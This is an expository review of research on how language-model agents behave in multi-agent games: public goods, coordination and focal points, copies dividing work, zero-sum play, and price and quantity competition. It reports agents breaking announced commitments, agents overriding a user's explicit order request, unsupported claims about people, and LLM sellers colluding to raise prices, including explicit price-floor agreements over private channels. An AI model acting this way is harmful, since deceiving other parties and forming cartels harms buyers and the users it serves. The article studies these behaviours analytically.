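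Qwen's groups failed because nearly all its agents paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Withholding the last payment was usually a mistake, even though it looks like the choice of a player who reasons backwards. An agent that has paid 18 units has 22 left. If its last payment of 2 decides whether the pool reaches the target, paying leaves it with a certain 20, and withholding leaves it with 22(1 − p) on average, where p is the probability of losing what it has left if the group misses the target. Withholding is therefore worse whenever p is above 1/11. Qwen's agents withheld the last payment just as often when it was needed as when the others' fair shares were enough, so last-round defection, like last-round cooperation, can be a habit.

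One agent with a habit of this kind can make a group of otherwise reliable agents fail. Groups of only Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Huynh and colleagues also simulated what happens when agents copy whoever earns more. Within a game, players who contribute less end up with more, so selection favoured Qwen in a population of six. In a randomly mixed population of thirty, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because Gemini agents often played together and benefited from reaching the target.

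### One agent per user

In the token-budget experiment described earlier, Paliskara and colleagues found that agents serving separate users achieved less than half as much as a single agent serving everyone. They made the same comparison in three other settings. In one, four users each wanted a code change merged before a deadline that not all of them could meet. In another, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so a routine patient had to reschedule.

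| Task | Model | Separate agents | One agent for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging code (share of best possible value) | Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls (patients successfully rebooked) | Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 93% |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 97% |

Several results suggest poor coordination rather than a social dilemma in these tasks, even though the users compete for a limited resource. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap at the clinic nearly disappeared when each patient gave all the facts in one call, which changed the information but not anyone's incentives. In the merging task, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well as a team with a leader, which reached 97%. Knowing the order does not remove the benefit of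 jumping the queue, although the agents may have treated the order as an instruction.

Communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents had 81% success when they could not message one another, compared with 70% when they could. Without messaging, they could still read shared patient notes.

In the last setting, agents handled shared food orders and travel bookings, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. The separate agents almost always sent the request to whichever agent placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent placed it before the message entered its context. Threats of punishment cannot make an agent honour a request it has not read. In 65–77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent changed the shared order or booking against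 the request. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support.

### Broken promises

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), false statements are easier to identify because the agents announce their moves. Five agents play ten rounds. In each round, every agent writes a private plan, announces an action to the group and then chooses its real action. Making an announcement doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, and agents don't have to do what they announced. After seeing the results, the agents rate how much they trust one another, and these ratings go into the next round's prompt. The study covers three models and six games, with twenty trials of each combination of models and game.

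| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (weakest link) | 61.9% (volunteer's dilemma) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (weakest link) | 96.7% (diner's dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (tragedy of the commons) | 98.6% (El Farol bar) |

These rates are for groups of identical models. In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so players benefit from accurate announcements. In the diner's dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each of them to order the expensive meal. Where agents broke their announcements most often, over 90% of the breaches already appeared in their private plans. The models wrote these plans on request, so the plans may not reveal what caused their choices.

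Agents that break their announcements do not always harm others. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents mostly announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which earned them 2.99 each, almost the best joint outcome. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often but ordered the expensive meal, and earned the equilibrium payoff of 2.00.

In mixed groups, Llama earned less than the other agents because it tended to order the cheap meal when they announced that they would. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 a round, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and the others 2.62. The gap lasted all ten rounds. Llama could have earned about 2 a round by ordering the expensive meal every time, as grim trigger would have done after the first defection.

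In groups that mixed Claude and GPT, the models learned to be honest but not to cooperate. In the first round, both models usually announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, they truthfully announced the expensive meal. Their average trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, while their payoffs stayed at 2.00.

Claude Opus 4.6's first-round choices are also relevant to whether it has a cooperative disposition. It always cooperated in the first round of Affonso's experiments, which included a diner's dilemma, but it usually defected in the first round of Shi and colleagues' experiments, before any other agent had given it a reason to retaliate. The groups were different, and Shi and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own outcome. A model's cooperation rate under one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour under another.

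## Coordination when several equilibria exist

Players who want the same outcome can still miss it if the game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose two agents each choose a number from 1 to 100, and both win a prize only if their numbers match. Every number gives an equilibrium, since an agent whose partner chooses 37 does best by choosing 37 too. But the payoffs don't favour 37 over any other number. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. The learning processes described earlier may settle on one equilibrium over many rounds, but agents that meet only once have to match on the first try.

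Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that a player whose strategy cannot depend on the names of the actions must choose all n actions with equal probability. Two such players match with probability 1/n, or 1% of the time when they choose among 100 numbers. To match more often, they need information that is not in the payoff table.

### Focal points

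The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people solve coordination problems using focal points, options that stand out to everyone. If two people are offered a prize for naming the same side of a coin, they usually succeed by both choosing heads.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) turns this idea into a simple model. Each player has a salience function, which scores each equilibrium by how much it stands out, and picks the one with the highest score. Two players with the same function always match, provided there are no ties, but players with different functions can fail to match even if each has a clear favourite.

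Symmetry can sometimes help players coordinate even when they find different options striking. For example, suppose two players must choose the same box from a row of five identical boxes, which they may be viewing from opposite sides. The two end boxes are interchangeable, as are the second and fourth, but the middle box has no counterpart. Both players can therefore choose it without knowing what else the other finds striking. With four boxes, this method fails because every box has a counterpart.

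The model can predict a choice only after someone has measured what the players find salient. Aharon and colleagues did this with 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments on people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their score is the probability that two random respondents match, multiplied by the number of options, so choosing at random gives a score of about 1.

| Respondents told to coordinate | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
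| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1.85 | 2.18 |
| Llama models (70 billion parameters) | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models (72 billion parameters) | 1.92 | 2.14 |

Each row pools answers from one model family. When Aharon and colleagues mixed Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's open models, people did clearly better than the mixed group on the Nottingham questions. Models from one family seem to have similar focal points, which helps them match one another but not necessarily other models or people.

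One Nottingham question offered a choice of champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People overwhelmingly chose money, and two people picked at random would match 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and would match 54% of the time. On a question about years, people mostly picked 2000, but many models picked 1979 because it was the only prime number in the list.

More reasoning did not improve coordination. When it reasoned more, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option in a list that the experimenters had shuffled. Telling the models that they and their partner were from Nottingham raised the scores in the table to 2.66 for Llama and 2.31 for Qwen.

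Focal points can also settle who gets what. In the Bargaining Table game, two players each have a square on a board and separately assign each disk to one of the two players. If they agree about a disk, the player they named gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. Any complete agreement is an equilibrium, so a board with five disks has 32 pure equilibria, including one in which a single player gets everything. A natural focal point is to give each disk to the player whose square is closer. Against recorded human choices, this rule earned the two sides a combined 65.6 points, while GPT-oss-120B earned 60.8 and pairs of people earned 51.5.

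### Conventions

A convention relies on precedent. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions as regular patterns of behaviour in a coordination problem that a population faces repeatedly. People in Britain drive on the left because they expect others to, and would drive on the right if they expected that instead. Lewis took the idea of a pure coordination game from Schelling and, as *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* explains, added the analysis of games that members of a population play repeatedly.

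Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the pattern, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits him with the first full philosophical analysis of it. This requirement is hard for AI agents from different developers to meet. Unless they share a history, they can draw conventions only from their training data or prompts, and an agent may assume that a convention exists when its partner has never adopted it.

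*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested for this mistake with a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both players gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a payoff of 5. She can also signal for free by leaving a light on or off, but the players have not agreed on what the light means.

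If Bob reads the signal correctly with probability q and always guesses, the average payoff from signalling is 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10. This exceeds the payoff of 5 from removing the wall only when q is above 3/4. With no convention, q is about 1/2 and the average payoff from signalling is about zero, so Alice should remove the wall.

Leading models from late 2025 often signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged that the choice was arbitrary, then decided that a lit lamp usually means a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, thought that a lit lamp naturally meant a dog. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall. Newer models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 removed it more often when it reasoned more.

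A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the agents to consistently remove the wall. It also made them too cautious in games where they had time to establish a convention. Hayler and colleagues still consider excessive caution the less serious error, which seems right when a misunderstanding could do serious harm.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had agents write strategies as code and improve them by playing against themselves. These agents achieved the best results to date with unfamiliar partners on two benchmarks, Overcooked V2 and Yokai. The code-writing agents in Hayler and colleagues' study, by contrast, did badly, often because they relied on alphabetical order or treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1. The difference may come from the chance to revise the code or from the choice of games. In the card game Hanabi, Chirra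 and colleagues gave their agents human players' conventions in plain language, which removes much of the need to guess.

### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter proposed that players can coordinate simply because they reason alike. In a 1983 essay reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), he describes sending twenty friends a prisoner's dilemma with the first section's payoffs in dollars. Each friend made a single choice to play against all nineteen others. Each would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

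Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone determines the answer to a prisoner's dilemma, all rational players must reach the same one. They should therefore compare only the outcomes in which everybody makes the same choice, and cooperate. He called this reasoning superrationality. Of the first seven friends whose answers he reports, five defected. One of them, Sidney Nagel, reasoned that he should treat the others' choices as fixed because his own would not affect them. A Nash equilibrium is tested the same way, and mutual cooperation is not one because each player would gain by defecting while the others cooperated. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and superrationality selects it over the worse one.

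Hofstadter's assumption is doubtful for people, but it can be literally true of software. Two copies of a deterministic program with the same input always make the same choice. If the program picks at random, the copies share the same probabilities. Suppose each cooperates with probability p in the prisoner's dilemma. Each then expects

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1. However, being copies does not make them reason in this way. Two copies that both follow Nagel's argument will both defect.

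Identical reasoning is less helpful when the players need to do different things. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, the Platonia dilemma, each of twenty people can win a billion dollars by sending a telegram, but only if nobody else sends one. If all twenty reach the same definite answer, they all lose. Their best common strategy is for each to send a telegram with probability 1/20, which produces a winner about 38% of the time.

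Hayler and colleagues tested whether models could take advantage of being copies. In Cat and Dog, a model with a stable view of what the light naturally means could safely signal to a copy of itself, as Gemini 3 Pro did. But when GPT-5.2 was told that its partner was an identical copy, it went from removing the wall in about 75% of games to 5%. Instead it turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could not use the light to work out which animal it was.

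### Copies that need to differ

Suppose two copies of a model each choose one of two tasks, A or B. Both get 1 if they choose different tasks, and 0 if they choose the same one. The game has two pure equilibria, one where the first copy chooses A and the second chooses B, and one where they do the reverse. If each copy independently chooses A with probability p, they choose different tasks with probability 2p(1 − p).

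| Probability that each copy picks A | They choose different tasks | They choose the same task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

A strong shared preference helps copies of an agent make the same choice, but it makes them collide when they need to divide work. If two copies choose between two tasks by sampling independently, they pick different tasks at most half the time. At that rate, copies that can detect a collision and try again need two attempts on average. Random choice works less well in larger groups. Four copies choosing among four equally likely tasks all pick different ones only 9% of the time.

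If one copy is labelled "first" and the other "second", and both know that the first takes A, they succeed every time. A shared signal can achieve the same, but it has to give the copies different instructions, as the traffic light does in the first section's example of a correlated equilibrium. A coin that both copies see is not enough by itself, because both may respond to heads by taking A.

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on two copies of a Qwen3.5 model. The copies had ten steps to collect eight balls without exchanging messages, and a copy could take a ball only if the other did not choose it in the same step. The experimenters prompted each copy to work out a division of labour from its role and what it could see. They first set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero.

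| Description of the two copies | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | 0.7% | 12.7% |
| A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| Leader and follower | 100% | 99.3% |

With an ordinary prompt, copies labelled leader and follower completed no episodes at temperature 0, because the labels did not indicate which balls belonged to which copy. Asking each copy to predict the other's choice helped, but the predictions were right only about 30% of the time when the copies had to separate, compared with over 90% when they had to meet.

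Ballestero and colleagues asked 301 people and 16 models from 2025 or earlier to answer twelve open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some respondents only had to give a valid answer, some gained by matching another respondent, and some gained by differing from another respondent.

| Chance that two respondents agree | No incentive | Matching pays | Differing pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
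| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Average over all pairs of models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models responded to the incentives. They chose the number 1 in 5.8% of cases when they had no incentive to match, and in 78.8% when they were rewarded for matching. When they were rewarded for differing, their written reasoning was also sensible and mostly favored obscure answers, but copies of a model often come up with the same obscure answer.

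Poor randomisation is only part of the explanation. When the models first listed up to 100 valid answers and then picked one at random, copies agreed 12% of the time, so they could have done much better than 27%. However, they did not use this method unprompted. Raising the temperature helped copies differ but made them worse at matching, so no single temperature suits both tasks. Telling models that they faced a copy improved their results by only about two percentage points in either task.

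### Conformity in larger groups

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports similar behaviour in more realistic work. When 30 agents based on the same model started building a computer game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch, or separate line of work in the code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Even if the other 12 names were all different, two agents picked at random would have chosen the same name 35% of the time.

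In another experiment, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They ran programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, but the system accepted only 117 jobs. This is weaker evidence of conformity, because checking more often may be each agent's best response whatever the others do, like inflating an order in the purchasing game, in which case different agents might also have flooded the queue.

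Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their payoffs. In a more varied group, some agents might have kept cooperating after the first defections. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, because they will have different contexts and often different underlying models.

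### Thirteen models in one-shot games

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how well copies of the same model coordinate across many kinds of game. They ran about 53,000 one-shot plays with 13 models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and 11 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The copies could not communicate, and their only information about each other was that they ran the same model.

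The score compares the players' total payoff, a, with three other totals. N is the total at the worst symmetric equilibrium, O is the best possible total and W is the worst. The score is

(a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) if a is below N.

The worst symmetric equilibrium therefore scores 0, the best outcome scores 1 and the worst outcome scores −1. In the two-task example, the symmetric equilibrium is to choose each task with equal probability, so N = 1, O = 2 and W = 0. Copies that each pick A 90% of the time average a total of 0.36, which gives a score of −0.64.

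A positive score often means that the models played a better Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, both players hunting hare scores 0 and both hunting stag scores 1, although both are equilibria. In Sinishaw and colleagues' example, a battle of the sexes, two agents "beat Nash" by choosing the same option, which is a pure equilibrium that gives them 3 and 2, while the mixed equilibrium gives them 1.2 each. But in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the models must depart from equilibrium to get a positive score.

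Gemini had a perfect score in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the battle of the sexes. Most open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. These scores could reflect superrational reasoning about a copy, or the models might have cooperated with any partner. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because it had no comparison group that faced an unknown partner.

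Anti-coordination games, in which players gain by choosing different actions, were the hardest for the open models. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5. In the two-task example, a score of −0.5 would mean that the players chose different tasks a quarter of the time, half as often as if they had each tossed a coin.

Sinishaw and colleagues attribute these failures to the copies having nothing to tell them apart. But Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games, and copies that behave identically cannot score above 0 if every pair of different actions has the same payoff. Luna's copies must have used some difference between them, most likely their positions as Player 1 and Player 2. The weaker models may have had the same information and failed to use it.

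Sinishaw and colleagues also ran games between two teams of two or three agents. In the threshold game, both teams are rewarded only if each reaches its own target. With two actions per agent, all 11 open models scored above zero in this game, but most scored below zero in several others. With three actions, nearly all scores were negative. Gemma 4 e4B had the highest score, 0.24 in the threshold game, but its score in the coordination game fell from 0.13 to −0.12.

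This may be because the agents have more combinations to consider. A team of three can divide itself among two actions in four ways and among three actions in ten ways. However, the number of actions made little difference in the two-player games, where it ranged from two to ten.

Sinishaw and colleagues left Gemini and Luna out of the team games because of the cost, so the collapse may be a weakness of small models. Even small models can avoid it when they have labels and a rule for using them. Yuan and colleagues' agents had both and succeeded almost every time at every team size tested.

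## Competition and collusion between agents

Agents that need to match one another's actions have to predict what their partners will do. A player in a two-player zero-sum game does not need to predict its opponent's actions, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent. Sellers in a market also compete, but they all gain if prices stay high. Their equilibrium strategies do not provide this guarantee, and their shared interest makes collusion possible.

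### Guarantees in two-player zero-sum games

Suppose a version of matching pennies pays the row player 3 if both coins show heads and 1 if both show tails, and the row player loses 1 if the coins differ. The column player's payoff is the negative of the row player's. If the row player shows heads with probability p, its average payoff is 4p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. The smaller of these is largest at p = 1/3, where both equal 1/3. The row player can therefore guarantee an average of at least 1/3 a round without knowing anything about the opponent. The column player can hold that average to 1/3 by showing heads with probability 1/3.

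Von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two figures coincide in every finite two-player zero-sum game. If u(x, y) is the row player's average payoff from the mixed strategies x and y, then

maxₓ minᵧ u(x, y) = minᵧ maxₓ u(x, y) = v.

The minimax value of the game is v. The exploitability of a strategy x is the amount by which its worst result falls short of that value, v − minᵧ u(x, y). In the example, a row player who tosses a fair coin gets 1 against heads but 0 against tails, so the strategy's exploitability is 1/3. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

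In two-player zero-sum games, the players' current payoffs cancel, so their deviation gains add up to the sum of their exploitabilities. If neither player can gain much by deviating, both are therefore hard to exploit. But an unexploitable strategy doesn't take full advantage of a weak opponent. Against a column player who always shows heads, the equilibrium strategy still averages 1/3 per round, whereas always showing heads would win 3.

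Poker programs rely on this guarantee. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta presented Cepheus, which plays two-player limit hold'em. They computed its strategy through self-play, using a method related to the no-regret rules described earlier. Its exploitability was about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand. Because the players alternate positions, the value of the game is zero, so even a perfect opponent could win no more than that amount per hand on average. Two years later, Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of the no-limit version. That game is too large for the same kind of calculation, so the evidence for Libratus's strength was mainly its results.

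With three players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player its equilibrium payoff, even in a zero-sum game. Suppose each player shows heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two gives 1 point to each of them. If all three toss fair coins, they are in equilibrium and average 0. But if two of them agree to always show the same side, the third differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 point a round. If the pair also picks its common side at random, no strategy can reduce the third player's average loss. The game is still zero-sum, but two of the players now have a common interest. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, had no guarantee of this kind.

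Mixed motives have the same effect with only two players. Hunting stag is an equilibrium strategy in the stag hunt, but a hunter who chooses it gets nothing if the other hunts hare.

### Two sellers choosing quantities

In a Cournot game, named after the economist who analysed it in 1838, sellers decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two sellers have no costs and the price is 1 − X, where X is their total output. A seller that produces x makes a profit of x(1 − X).

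If the other seller produces y, the best response is x = (1 − y)/2. Both sellers are at a best response only when each produces 1/3. A cartel would instead choose the total output X that maximises total profit, X(1 − X). That output is 1/2, or 1/4 each. This is not an equilibrium of a single round, because the best response to 1/4 is 3/8.

| Outcome | Output of each seller | Price | Profit of each seller | Buyers' surplus |
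| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Joint optimum for the sellers | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| One seller cheats | 3/8 and 1/4 | 3/8 | 9/64 and 3/32 | 25/128 |

The sellers face a social dilemma, which they can overcome in a repeated game with the grim trigger strategy from the section on cooperation. Colluding forever is worth (1/8)/(1 − γ). Cheating yields 9/64 once and the equilibrium profit of 1/9 from then on. Collusion is at least as good when

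1/8 ≥ (1 − γ) × 9/64 + γ × 1/9,

which gives γ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53. The same calculation for more sellers requires a discount factor of at least 0.57 with three, 0.64 with five and 0.75 with ten, so theory predicts that larger cartels are harder to sustain.

Cooperation between the sellers harms the buyers, who are not players in the game, whereas in earlier sections cooperation was the outcome to hope for. The buyers' surplus, the difference between what they would be willing to pay and what they do pay, falls from 2/9 to 1/8. The sellers together gain 1/36 from colluding, while the buyers lose 7/72, three and a half times as much. Anything that makes agents better at cooperating could therefore also make them better at forming cartels.

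### Language models in quantity games

Yao and colleagues had Gemini Pro agents play both this game and the bidding game described earlier. In the bidding game, the agents bid well below the equilibrium only when a cooperative prompt recommended it. Another prompt asked for the highest total payoff over several rounds but gave no such advice. Agents with that prompt changed their choices very slowly, and the results depended on their random first moves. The second prompt is a fairer test of whether the agents cooperate on their own initiative, and the results give little sign that they do.

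The quantity game used the same profit function with 15 in place of 1, so the equilibrium output is 5 each and the joint optimum is 3.75 each. In one run, both agents started at 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75. Yao and colleagues describe these choices with the same utility as the low bids, which in symbols is

Vᵢ = πᵢ + θ Σ πⱼ − (κ/2) Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

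where πᵢ is agent i's own profit, the sums run over the other agents, θ is the weight on the others' profits (as agent i estimates them) and κ is the weight on choosing similar outputs. If κ is zero, an output of 4 against 5 implies θ = 0.4, and 3.75 against 3.75 implies θ = 1.

These weights describe the agents' behavior only loosely. Each round gives only one output per agent, which isn't enough to determine two weights, so the researchers sometimes had to assume that one of them was zero. The weights also change from round to round. When the researchers made an opponent raise its output to 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat, the agent raised its own output to 5 and the estimate of θ dropped to zero. Once the opponent cut its output to 2.5, the agent went back to 3.75. In the last round of another test, an agent played its best response. Real concern for the other seller would not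 vanish when no rounds remain, so the pattern looks more like strategic cooperation with punishment.

With more than two agents, cooperation broke down when they could see the total output but not each agent's share, even though a seller needs only the total to calculate its profit. Agents also stopped cooperating and played best responses when one valued the good much more than the other.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, studied a more complicated quantity game, in which firms can also invest to reduce their costs. When language models, mainly the now old GPT-4, played one another, they produced less than the equilibrium amount, and the price sometimes reached twice its equilibrium level. Deshpande and Jacobson argue that poor play doesn't explain this, because the same models did well against opponents that followed equilibrium or best-response rules,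 and their investment choices, which don't affect the price directly, were close to optimal.

Prices returned to roughly the equilibrium level when a few of the largest firms were required to play best responses. The two-seller game shows why a rule like this can work. A seller that always plays its best response will not join a cartel, and the other seller, knowing this, does best to produce 1/2. The first seller then produces 1/4, and the price falls to 1/4, which is below the equilibrium price.

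### Competing on price

In a Bertrand game, sellers choose prices instead of quantities. In the simplest version, the goods are identical and the seller with the lowest price gets all the customers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a market with demand for 1,000 units, a cost of 0.10 per unit and a price ceiling of 0.36, above which nobody buys. Prices on the standard grid are 0.013 apart.

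Two sellers at the ceiling price share a profit of 260, or 130 each. If one undercuts by a single step, it earns 247 and the other earns nothing. Undercutting remains profitable at every lower price until both are two steps above cost, where it would halve the margin and double the sales, leaving profit unchanged. So 0.126 is the highest price that both can charge in equilibrium, each earning 13. If the sellers threaten to respond to any undercutting by returning to that price forever, they can sustain the ceiling price whenever γ is at least 1/2.

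When products differ, a seller that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some customers, and the equilibrium price is well above cost. Most experiments on pricing algorithms use this kind of market.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran such a market with two Q-learning programs. Each program keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each price it could charge after each combination of recent prices. After every round, it moves one entry towards the profit it just earned plus the discounted value of its best next choice. It mostly tries prices at random at first, then gradually shifts to the ones with the highest estimates.

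The pricing programs eventually earned 70–90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make over the competitive outcome. They could not communicate and had no instructions to collude, but they learned to punish a price cut for a while and then return to high prices. With typical settings, this took about 850,000 rounds on average, which is far too long for most real markets.

Calvano and colleagues point out that high prices alone do not prove collusion, because sellers may have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. They therefore tested programs that had no reason to collude. When the discount factor was only 0.35, the programs got 16% of the extra profit. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish rivals, also priced almost competitively. In one setting they examined closely, about half of the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

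Sellers can keep prices high because they fail to learn, as happened with UCB, an algorithm that favours prices it has tried too little to rule out. In the winner-takes-all market of Bichler and colleagues, two UCB sellers were still charging close to the ceiling after ten million rounds, while most other standard algorithms had reached competitive prices. The UCB sellers' one-round deviation gains added up to 217. Two disciplined colluders at the ceiling would have gains of 117 each, or 234 in total, so an analyst cannot use this measure to distinguish a failure to learn from a successful cartel. The analyst has to find out how the rival would respond in later rounds.

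### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in the same type of market. Each agent saw prices and its own results from up to 100 previous rounds, and wrote plans for its next turn. The researchers told the agents to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices rose above the equilibrium within 300 rounds, so language models do not need the long training that makes Q-learning impractical.

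The wording of the prompt affected how far prices rose. When the prompt repeated that profit was the goal, the sellers' total profits came close to the monopoly level. Prices were substantially lower, though still above the equilibrium, when it mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Fish and colleagues also rewound their simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This made the agent set higher prices, which suggests that the prospect of retaliation helps keep prices high. The August 2026 version of their paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

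Anthropic ran a Bertrand game with three to eight agents, each with the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. The agreement was not enforceable, but it solved the equilibrium selection problem because every agent then knew which high price to charge.

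Anthropic reports that the agents also colluded without a communication channel, matching one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. This is weaker evidence of collusion, because sellers of identical goods also charge identical prices in the competitive equilibrium. The margin over cost would be more informative, but Anthropic's account does not give it, the number of runs or the models used in this experiment.

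In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) compared four inexpensive models with little or no reasoning. Groups of four sellers, all running the same model, played 200 rounds without communicating. The equilibrium price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

| Model | Average price | Share of the extra profit from perfect collusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
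| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.62 | −15% |

GPT-5 Nano's sellers charged more than a monopolist would and earned less than they would have by competing. Buyers were worse off than under a cartel. Gemini's average price was also too high, because in four of the twenty runs all the sellers stayed at 3.00. Every Gemini seller opened at that price, and every Claude seller opened at 2.50. As in the coordination games, copies of a model shared a focal point, which was not always a good one.

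Even the profitable markets may not have been in equilibrium. If three sellers charge 2.05, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini responded to a new undercut with its own price cut only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. With so little retaliation, a seller could probably have gained by undercutting, so habit may have done more than the threat of retaliation to keep prices high. However, most of the undercuts were probably small, and the models might have reacted more strongly to a large one.

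### One model under two set-ups

Bichler and colleagues showed that the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, can keep prices high or drive them down, depending on the set-up. In one set-up, the model was given a list of both sellers' recent prices and set a new price every round. In the other, it was given only a summary of how each of its own prices had performed. It then chose a probability for each price, and those probabilities applied for the next 25 or 50 rounds. Both set-ups used the winner-takes-all market. Buyers kept 15% of the total surplus when both sellers used the first set-up and 95% when both used the second.

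To find the cause, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history cut the excess over the equilibrium price roughly in half, and all the changes together cut it to 13% of the gap between the equilibrium and monopoly prices. Each version had five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

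Hiding the rival's price does not always help buyers. Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent of the first type with one that saw summaries and chose probabilities every round. When each agent could see the other's price, the first stayed at the ceiling while the second sometimes went one step below it, and the second took 66% of the profit. When the second agent could not see its rival's price, it still learned from its own sales that high prices worked. Prices rose and fell in cycles but remained well above the competitive level, and the second agent took 71% of the profit. Each result comes from a single run.

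These figures suggest a game among the owners, who choose how to deploy the model. The table combines the results with visible prices, as rough percentages of the monopoly profit, and labels the two types of agent "anchor" and "undercutter".

| Owners' choices | Anchor | Undercutter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Anchor** | 42, 42 | 33, 65 |
| **Undercutter** | 65, 33 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs have the same order as in the hawk-dove game, so each owner does better with the type of agent the other is not using. This gives two pure equilibria, each with one anchor and one undercutter, and in both of them buyers pay close to the monopoly price. The table is only suggestive, because the figures for two undercutters come from agents that updated less often and could not see the rival's price. Still, an owner who can choose the set-up will not necessarily choose the one that keeps prices low.

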